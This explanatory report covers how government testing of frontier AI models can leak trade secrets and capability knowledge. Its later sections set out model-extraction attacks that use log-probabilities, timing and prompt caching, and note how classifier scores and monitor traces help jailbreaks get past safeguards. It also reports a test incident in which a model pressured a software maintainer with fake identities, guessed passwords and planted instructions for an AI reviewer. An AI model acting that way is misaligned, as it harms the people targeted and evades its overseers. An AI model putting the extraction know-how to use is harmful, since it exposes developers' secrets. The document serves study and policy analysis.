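# How government testing of AI models can leak trade secrets and knowledge of capabilities

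## Government testing of AI models and what can leak from it

Governments test powerful AI models to learn what they can do and how they might cause harm. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that bear on national security, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which happens before the developer releases the model. CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, is the official testing body in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is its counterpart in the United Kingdom.

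A developer can have its model tested without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers guard the weights most closely because anyone who has them can run a copy. Testers can do a great deal with black-box access, in which they send inputs to the model and read its outputs without seeing the weights or internal workings. Even so, they learn things that the developer has not made public, some of which would be worth money to a rival company or useful to a foreign government.

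### The testers and their agreements

A 2023 executive order under President Joe Biden established CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although many had expected the new administration to shift the centre's focus from safety to speeding up AI development. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which probably explains the name. The centre signed its current agreements under the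 name CAISI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former employee of the AI developer Anthropic, left after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now fills in. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

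The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in 2025. Like CAISI, it has relied on developers' consent. Most leading Western developers are American, so much of what AISI learns concerns foreign companies, a difference from CAISI that matters for secrecy.

In the first American agreements, made in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships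 to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

Several terms in the NIST announcement affect what can leak. Developers often supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, so CAISI's testers see abilities that ordinary customers never will. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year,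 which gives it good reason to borrow experts from elsewhere, but doing so increases the number of people who know something about an unreleased product.

NIST also says the agreements are meant in part to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of the state of international AI competition. Testing is therefore partly intended to show officials how a company's model compares with those of its competitors.

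### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

American developers now face a second process, under Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking ability. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the aim as giving the government an "early look" at certain powerful models. The White House described a broader aim in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, saying that developers would share their most advanced cyber models to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own defences. By that description, officials will use the models as well as test them.

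Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, contains the testing provisions. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting other officials. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and CAISI does not appear in the order.

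The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company can also work with officials to choose these partners, who get early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days end with this limited release, so if the public launch comes later, officials may know a model well for much longer than a month before everyone else can try it.

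Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use matter because an official could act on the information without disclosing it. But the order left the details of all these protections to the framework, and two other clauses weaken them. One lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and its wording doesn't limit a developer to assessments of its own models. The other, in Section 5, says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would need some other law or a contract to sue.

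Under Section 3, the order also cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that participation is voluntary "in name only", given how the administration treated Anthropic in June. If that is right, developers have less bargaining power over confidentiality than the order's text suggests, because they cannot easily decline to participate.

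A White House official said on 3 August in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework had met its deadline, but the administration would not reveal its contents. A day later, three sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that there was no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details.

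People briefed on the White House meetings described the document for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and limited which employees could use them during the review. The models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and companies heard that they should submit models close to release rather than early versions. This documented leak revealed the government's rules, not a company's secrets. It also leaves open the important question of who owns the high-security environments. The weights need not move if the developers own them, but government ownership would remove some of the protection that black-box access gives a developer.

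Attempts to get the framework's text have failed so far. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest in it was blacked out. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came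 despite an agreement between the two sides in September. As of early December 2026, no publication of the framework had been reported.

When the government refused to release the records, it had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. Officials said they withheld these because the names came from confidential customer lists. The process therefore collects commercial information unrelated to how a model performs. The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was final, which suggests that companies were handing over customer data before the rules for protecting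 it were finished.

### Trade secrets and capability insight

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Customer lists are a familiar example, but the more important ones in AI are technical, such as the design of a model, the selection and cleaning of its training data, and the methods that greatly improved its performance. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies joining the federal process might face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attempts to break their models. A developer that gives officials such material without a promise of confidentiality may weaken its claim that it took reasonable steps to keep the material secret.

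Much of what testers learn is capability insight, which is knowledge of what a model can do, how reliably and at what cost, whether or not the law treats it as a trade secret. Suppose a government tester runs a model and finds that it can break into a typical company network in six attempts out of ten, for about $30 an attempt. The developer may never have recorded that result, but it is still valuable to a competitor deciding what to build next, to an investor, and to a military planner. It loses value quickly, because once the model is on sale, anyone with an account and some skill can measure roughly the same thing, except where safeguards prevent it.

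### Disclosure, onward disclosure and use

People who worry about leaks from testing often have different events in mind. The break-in figure above can serve to separate them.

When the tester works out the figure, the developer has disclosed it to the tester. The developer agreed to this disclosure, which is a normal part of testing. NIST itself documents it thoroughly, describing the access and counting the evaluations. But the developer may have revealed more than it agreed to if the tester can infer things from the outputs that nobody meant to show.

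Onward disclosure occurs when the tester passes the figure to someone else, such as another agency, an allied government, a rival developer or a newspaper. The tester might do this on instructions, by mistake or for money. Theft from the tester's computers has the same result. Sharing within the US government is documented and intended, as the TRAINS arrangement shows. For theft, the Congressional Research Service says that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, but it cites no case in which this has happened.

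An official who learned the figure in a safety test can also use it for another purpose without disclosing it. The official might rely on it when deciding which company gets a defence contract, whether to restrict a model's export, or how to advise a domestic company that the government favours. This is the hardest of these events to detect, because no one discloses anything. It is also the hardest to define when the permitted purposes are as broad as those NIST and the White House have announced. Using test results to judge the state of international competition, for example, is a purpose of the CAISI agreements.

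### One model's passage through a test

A hypothetical example shows where each of these can occur. Larkfield, an American developer, has finished a model named Heron and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April.

In mid-January, Larkfield asks the government whether Heron is likely to count as a covered frontier model. To get an answer, it has to reveal that Heron exists, when it will launch and roughly how good it is at hacking. It also sends a list of customers who might become trusted partners. Officials therefore have a release date and a customer list that Larkfield's competitors would like to see before anyone has run a test.

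Access opens on 30 January. Larkfield keeps the weights on its own servers and gives the testers an account on a version of Heron with the safeguards removed. Over two weeks, the testers give Heron 200 break-in tasks, with ten attempts at each, and save 2,000 transcripts. The transcripts show how often Heron succeeds and how long it takes. If Larkfield has switched on the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), the transcripts also show how Heron approaches a problem, and the testers may learn more than Larkfield intended.

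Testing can also reveal government knowledge to the company. Larkfield's servers keep an access log of who queried the model, when, with what inputs and with what results. The company's engineers could use it to see which attacks the government is most worried about. The testers can avoid that by moving the work to a classified system, but then Larkfield can't see what they are doing with Heron, and a copy of the model may have to be moved to that system.

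In the third week, an analyst makes a table comparing Heron's results with those of four other companies' models, which the same office tested earlier. Heron is ahead on break-ins and behind on writing ordinary software. None of the five developers has this table, and each would learn something from it. The analyst presents it to a dozen people from other agencies who had no part in the testing, some of whom deal with Larkfield's competitors in their regular jobs. Larkfield probably agreed to this onward disclosure within the government when it signed. If one of the dozen describes the table to a friend at a rival company, that goes beyond what Larkfield agreed to, and Larkfield may never find out.

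The NSA then designates Heron as covered. The test scores stay classified, but anyone who hears of the designation learns that Heron crossed the threshold. The trusted partners could infer this from the terms on which they receive the model on 1 March. Meanwhile, an official elsewhere in the administration reads the summary and starts drafting limits on Heron's sale abroad. He has told outsiders nothing, but he is using the results in a way that Larkfield may not have foreseen when it asked for the test.

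Most of the knowledge about the model's capabilities loses its value after 1 April, because Larkfield's rivals can then buy access and run their own tests. The results from the version without safeguards stay valuable for longer, as do the transcripts, the customer list and whatever the testers remember when they change jobs.

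## What testers receive from developers and what the access logs show

In the example above, Larkfield gave its testers an account on Heron with the safeguards removed. Without sharing the weights, a real developer can also show testers the reasoning traces, explain how its safeguards work, hand over internal documents and have its engineers meet the testers every week. Each addition tends to make the test more reliable but also gives the testers information that the public doesn't have.

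### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside testers can get into three categories: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box, in order of increasing depth. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and lets testers train it further on examples they choose. White-box access gives testers the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the gradients (the signals that show how to adjust it in training).

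In this scheme, black-box access can include reading reasoning traces, switching off safety filters and querying versions of the model that the developer saved partway through training. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a government had only black-box access, even if the testers saw several things that no customer has seen.

The security risk rises with the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access keeps a developer's secrets fairly safe. With grey-box access, testers may be able to work out details of the model's architecture, and with white-box access they might recover some of its internal numbers or even the weights. The evidence for these risks is published research attacks, and the paper cites no case of a government tester carrying one out. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

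The paper combines depth, information and time into three access levels. Level 1 is black-box access with little information, Level 2 is grey-box access with more information, and Level 3 is white-box access with nearly all of it. The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are about as long, if they are calendar days.

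Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by testers unlikely and say that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for developers. That judgement depends on developers and testers adopting protective measures. It also covers leaks and misuse by evaluators in general, whereas a government may have its own uses for what it learns.

### What each kind of access reveals

A version with reduced safeguards shows the most a model can do, because it rarely refuses and no filter interrupts it. Military planners and rival developers would like to know that, and the knowledge stays useful after the public launch. Government testers are often not the only outsiders who have it. Anthropic offers vetted people and organisations Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than its public counterpart, Fable 5.1. A much larger group, about 50,000 contractors, used Anthropic's models without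 the biology filters between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Reasoning traces show how a model breaks a problem down, which approaches it drops and whether it suspects a test. A rival would want them as training material, and they stay useful until the rival's own model reasons equally well. The traces of a safety monitor, a second model that watches the first for misuse, show why it flagged one message and let another through, which helps anyone trying to get past it. The monitor's traces lose most of their value when the developer replaces it.

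Log-probabilities come from the scores, or logits, that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers want them because they save work. To find out how often a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, a tester who sees only text might ask it 1,000 times and count 70 dangerous answers. A log-probability of −2.66 for that answer gives the same 7% after one query, because e^−2.66 is about 0.07. But researchers have shown that someone with enough of these numbers can also work out the width of the model's internal layers. A competitor could use that width to estimate the model's size and running costs for as long as the developer sells the model or builds successors on the same design.

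Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and it shows how easily someone could train the safeguards away. Testers create some of the sensitive material themselves, since a set of examples that reliably removes a model's refusals would be useful to anyone who could fine-tune the same model, and perhaps its successors. Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers, so anyone who pays can learn some of this.

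Testers who know how a model's safeguards work can find jailbreaks, prompts that get past them, much faster. Scores from a classifier, a filter that rates how suspicious a message looks, are especially helpful. A tester can change a few words, see whether the score drops and try again, while an outside attacker learns only whether the filter blocked the message. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want this knowledge most, though a rival developer building its own filters could use it too.

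Knowledge of a single flaw may lose its value within days. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company took one business day to fix an attack that CAISI had found on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The attack had worked about half the time. A flaw in the overall design can last much longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers found one jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards.

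A tester who sees intermediate versions of a model can tell how fast it is improving and, with enough of them, which stage of training brought the gains. Competitors and investors would want to know both. News that the model exists is worth little after launch, but knowing which training stage worked can still help a rival a model generation later. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. This protects the files from theft, but someone with permission to query an early version can still learn from its answers.

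Technical documents vary more than anything else on the list. Charnock and colleagues would have a cautious developer list the topics it excluded from its training data, and a fully open one give the proportions of each kind of data, its filtering rules and its methods for generating artificial examples. These fuller details are ordinary trade secrets, and they probably keep their value longest, because a developer uses much the same methods for its next model. The worry is mostly theoretical for now, since Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond their minimal level on training data.

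Talking with staff gives evaluators knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which approaches the engineers gave up and which weaknesses still worry them. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry this knowledge from one to another. They cite no case of this happening at an AI developer. Such a leak would be hard to detect because a remark in a meeting leaves little trace. The evaluator also can't return this knowledge when the test ends.

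A developer can substitute some of these items for others. If it is worried about sharing documents, it can offer deeper access to the model instead, and giving testers log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period.

### What AISI and CAISI have received

The fullest public accounts date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the British side and mentions "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from both companies. The table combines these accounts with what the institutes disclosed in 2026. "Not mentioned" means none of these sources lists the item, though the institute may still have received it.

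| What testers can receive | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with reduced safeguards | From OpenAI and Anthropic | From Anthropic; developers supply them "frequently", according to NIST |
| Reasoning traces | From OpenAI's safety monitors and from Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Not mentioned |
| Safeguard designs | From both companies, with Anthropic's classifier scores | From Anthropic, with classifier scores |
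| Early versions | Safeguard prototypes from both companies; Anthropic's systems at several stages of development | Anthropic's systems at several stages of development; early access to ChatGPT Agent |
| Internal documents | OpenAI's guidance on biological misuse; Anthropic's known weaknesses and lists of prohibited requests | The same kinds of document from Anthropic |
| Contact with staff | Roughly weekly with OpenAI; daily with Anthropic in critical phases | Daily with Anthropic in critical phases |
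| Log-probabilities and fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Details of training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

By the standards of Charnock and colleagues, the institutes have learned far more about safeguards than Level 1 requires, but the published accounts show none of the log-probabilities or fine-tuning that belong to Level 2. That makes sense if the main purpose was to find weaknesses in the safeguards. It also means that the best-documented disclosures would help an attacker more than a competitor. One exception is ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and a competitor could use that knowledge.

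OpenAI also turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts and built special configurations based on AISI's earlier findings. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In their descriptions of the testing, neither the companies nor the institutes report that any of this material leaked. They wrote those descriptions to promote the partnerships, though, and a developer might not know if a tester had disclosed something.

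Testers sometimes get less than these lists suggest. Charnock and colleagues say that AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, citing Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI tested the model, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A tester's knowledge of a model's defences may therefore be out of date by launch day.

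AISI's access also became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, which it had never done with an earlier model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The British government announced on 12 October that early access would continue. But the minister responsible would not promise that the arrangement was permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

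Much less is known about what other developers provide. NIST's announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI doesn't list the access each company gives, or state who keeps the logs or for how long. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may specify some of these details for the NSA's process.

### The tester's copy of the log

A test usually leaves two records, one with the tester and one with the developer. The tester's record contains the inputs and outputs, and may also include each answer's response time and version label, along with any error messages. These details can be revealing when the model is unreleased. If Heron generates 80 tokens a second in the first week of testing and 140 in the second, under the same version label, the testers can tell that Larkfield has changed something, perhaps the hardware or the model itself. An error message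 might reveal the longest input that Heron accepts. If the version label changes every two days, Larkfield is probably still working on the model, and the launch date may slip.

Testers accumulate these records over time. After an incident in July 2026, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of its past evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An archive of that size shows how models have changed over the years, including versions that never went on sale.

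A test log can show in detail what a model did and what it considered doing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 attempts, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's staff could reconstruct from the transcripts how Mythos 5 had researched the maintainers of a software project, invented identities to pressure one of them into accepting malicious code, and considered adopting a new identity when someone challenged it.

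AISI then published parts of the reasoning traces, including a passage in which Mythos 5 considered whether the website it was using was real. Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, so most of the public and Anthropic's competitors could not have obtained these traces themselves. This is a documented case of a tester disclosing material from its logs, although AISI did so deliberately and for a safety purpose. AISI withheld the names of five of the seven models.

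Information about a government test also reached the open internet through the model being tested. One of the agents posted public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found. AISI describes the messages as being about the challenge, and nothing in its description suggests that they exposed Anthropic's trade secrets. But the testers had not foreseen this route, and AISI's security team noticed the activity only when its general monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

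### The developer's copy of the log

Suppose Larkfield's server log shows that 60 of Heron's 200 tasks involved water plant control systems. Larkfield's engineers could reasonably guess that officials were worried about an attack on the water supply. They would also have the test questions, and if these ended up in the training data for Larkfield's next model, its scores would rise without a real gain in ability. A spy who broke into Larkfield's servers would learn the same things about the government.

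Developers can search such records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which its model Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found four incidents, all in hacking tests designed by the same outside partner. One had happened in January and didn't come to light until August, so a developer can keep a full record without anyone reading it.

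Anthropic has studied a government hacking test in similar detail. On 23 October 2026 it published its own analysis of the AISI incident, described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Besides the most serious attempt, the company examined eight others. In six of them Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test, and in five it had tried to plant instructions for an AI system that might review its code. Anthropic may have used its own server records or copies from AISI. It could also have noticed mistakes in the test, since some tasks prohibited access to the network that the intended solution required. AISI had already published its own account, so this was cooperation, not a leak. No source describes a developer using its logs to prepare a model for a government's questions, though this remains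 a fear.

Governments also pass on some of this knowledge deliberately. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories helped Anthropic build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic. The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could do the same. Officials evidently thought the safety gain justified giving some indication of which questions concern them.

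Classified testing hides the government's questions from the developer, but a developer can also lose track of questions asked on its own servers. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biology filters for its contractors also stopped the recording of suspicious messages, so the company could find those messages later only by going back through the raw transcripts. A developer that used a similar setting for government testers would have the same trouble working out what they had asked.

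## Working out a model's architecture from its answers

Several thousand sets of log-probabilities can reveal the width of a model's internal layers and a scrambled copy of its last layer. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 on OpenAI's commercial models, using the same interface as ordinary customers. Other methods need only the model's text or the time it takes to answer, but give rougher clues to its size or design. Researchers outside government developed all of these methods, and no public report describes a government tester using one on a developer's model.

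### How the scores give away the width

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, its layers turn everything written so far into a list of d numbers, the final hidden state h. The number d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer then multiplies h by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × h

W has one row for each token and d columns. In a large model, d is usually in the thousands, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. All 100,000 scores therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, which leaves a pattern in the scores.

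A toy model with five tokens and d = 2 shows the pattern. The table gives each token's row of W and its logits after three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| horse | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

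To get the score for "bird" after prompt 2, the model calculates 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the last three columns. But in every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. A fourth prompt would give another mixture of the same two columns, because h has only two numbers that can vary. The outsider can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing W or h.

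When a table of logits has thousands of columns, an analyst detects such relationships by calculating the table's singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each independent direction. For the toy model they are 9.5, 4.5 and 0, so the columns fill only two dimensions. A real server rounds its numbers, which makes the values that would otherwise be zero tiny instead, so the analyst looks for a sharp drop. The drop comes after the d-th value, provided the table covers more than d prompts and more than d tokens.

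Commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities, not logits. For a given prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every token (3.52 after prompt 1 in the toy model), so subtracting each column's average removes the difference. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the limit of d dimensions also applies to the probabilities.

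The columns also contain a scrambled copy of the last layer, W. In the toy model, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 table of the two hidden states. The outsider doesn't know that table, so many versions of W would fit the columns equally well.

### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried the method on six open-weight models, so they could check their results against the published weights. For Pythia-1.4B, the singular values dropped after the 2,047th, one short of the model's true width of 2,048. Five of the six estimates were within one of the true width. The sixth, for GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768, but the researchers found that this model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

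OpenAI's interface was harder to attack because it showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it offered a logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's own first choice. They then took the difference between each boosted token's log-probability and that of the first choice, and subtracted the bias to get the true difference between their logits. They repeated this with other groups of four to fill in the rest of the column.

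With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models. It found the width of ada (1,024) for $1, and the widths of babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) for $2 each. Recovering the scrambled last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, finding the width cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that both widths were correct but asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that extracting the last layer would cost another $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and did not do it.

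Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop in the singular values between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Developers usually choose a power of two for the width, so they took the true width to be 4,096 and suggested that about 500 corrupted answers could explain the excess. This is weaker evidence than a drop at exactly 4,096 would have been. The other team's figure could settle the question, but OpenAI asked them to withhold it.

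OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts. Those log-probabilities would have made the attack even cheaper. One defence the researchers proposed, forbidding logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It doesn't stop the attack, because a customer can keep raising a token's bias until it becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of this slower method to put people off.

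Some of the weakness remained more than a year later, when *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that customers could still use logit bias to find the log-probability of any token through OpenAI's interfaces. Google and Anthropic gave customers no log-probabilities for Gemini and Claude, according to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which estimates them by requesting the next token after the same text many times and counting the results. Counting is too imprecise to find a model's width. Measuring a 1% probability to within a hundredth of its value takes about a million samples, and most of the vocabulary would never appear.

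The 2025 paper also describes an attempt to recover more of the last layer. Most models adjust the hidden state to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which confines the logits to the surface of an ellipse in d dimensions. Someone who worked out the exact shape of the ellipse could undo much of the scrambling. The researchers did this for a model with a million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a width of 64. But the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model 4,096 wide would take about 69 billion times as long.

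### Response speed

Ordinary customers can still time a model's answers. To write a token, a chip must read the parameters it needs from memory, which sets a minimum time per token. If each parameter takes two bytes, the minimum is 2P/B seconds, where P is the number of parameters read and B is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second.

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) gives an example where both the model and the hardware are public. The model has 1.48 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and ran on a graphics card that reads 936 billion bytes a second, which allows at most 316 samples a second. The measured peak was 200. Someone who knew the card but not the model would estimate from that peak that the model had 2.3 billion parameters, 58% too many. If they also assumed one byte per parameter, they would get 4.7 billion.

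It is harder to infer a model's size from its speed when the model runs on a commercial service. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that a provider chooses how many chips to use and how many requests to process together, and can accept slower answers to lower its costs. Slow answers may therefore come from a large model or from a provider that is saving money.

Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, process each token. According to Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active. Even a perfect estimate of its active parameters would account for only 3% of the total. Speed is also an imperfect guide to the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *MoE vs dense models inference* points out that having fewer of them speeds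 up a model only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, which is sometimes not the case.

Analysts have still used speed to estimate model size, usually together with price. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, because it produced around 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million tokens. The Decoder reported that the same approach gave about 200 billion for GPT-4o. Estimates from speed and price have an acknowledged error of a factor of two or more. A forum comment, *2025 Frontier Model Sizes*, instead estimated size from the memory of the servers that each developer was thought to use, assuming that the models would roughly fill it.

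### Prompt caching

Timing can also reveal something about a model's design. Providers often cache, or save, the intermediate calculations for a recent prompt, so that another prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for such caching in the autumn of 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, then prompts that shared the first 95% of those letters, and compared 250 response times for these later prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. A test of a chat model cost at most $8.44. They found caching at eight providers, accepting a result only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

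One result revealed a detail that OpenAI had not published about text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The model responded faster to a prompt that differed from an earlier one only at the end. The saved calculations can be reused in that case only if the calculation for each token ignores all later tokens. So if the model is a transformer, the standard type of language model, it must have a decoder-only design. This would be no secret for a chatbot, because nearly all chatbots are built that way.

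The method very rarely gives false alarms, but it can miss caching. DeepSeek openly caches prompts, yet the researchers found no difference in its response times. They also found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily they could detect its cache, so the test doesn't help estimate parameter counts. At seven providers, customers in different organisations shared a cache, so one customer could check whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. This would be a risk for a government tester using a public service. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

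### Size from what a model remembers

Earlier research estimated that a model can store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows many obscure facts can't be very small. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Li could then estimate a closed model's size from its score.

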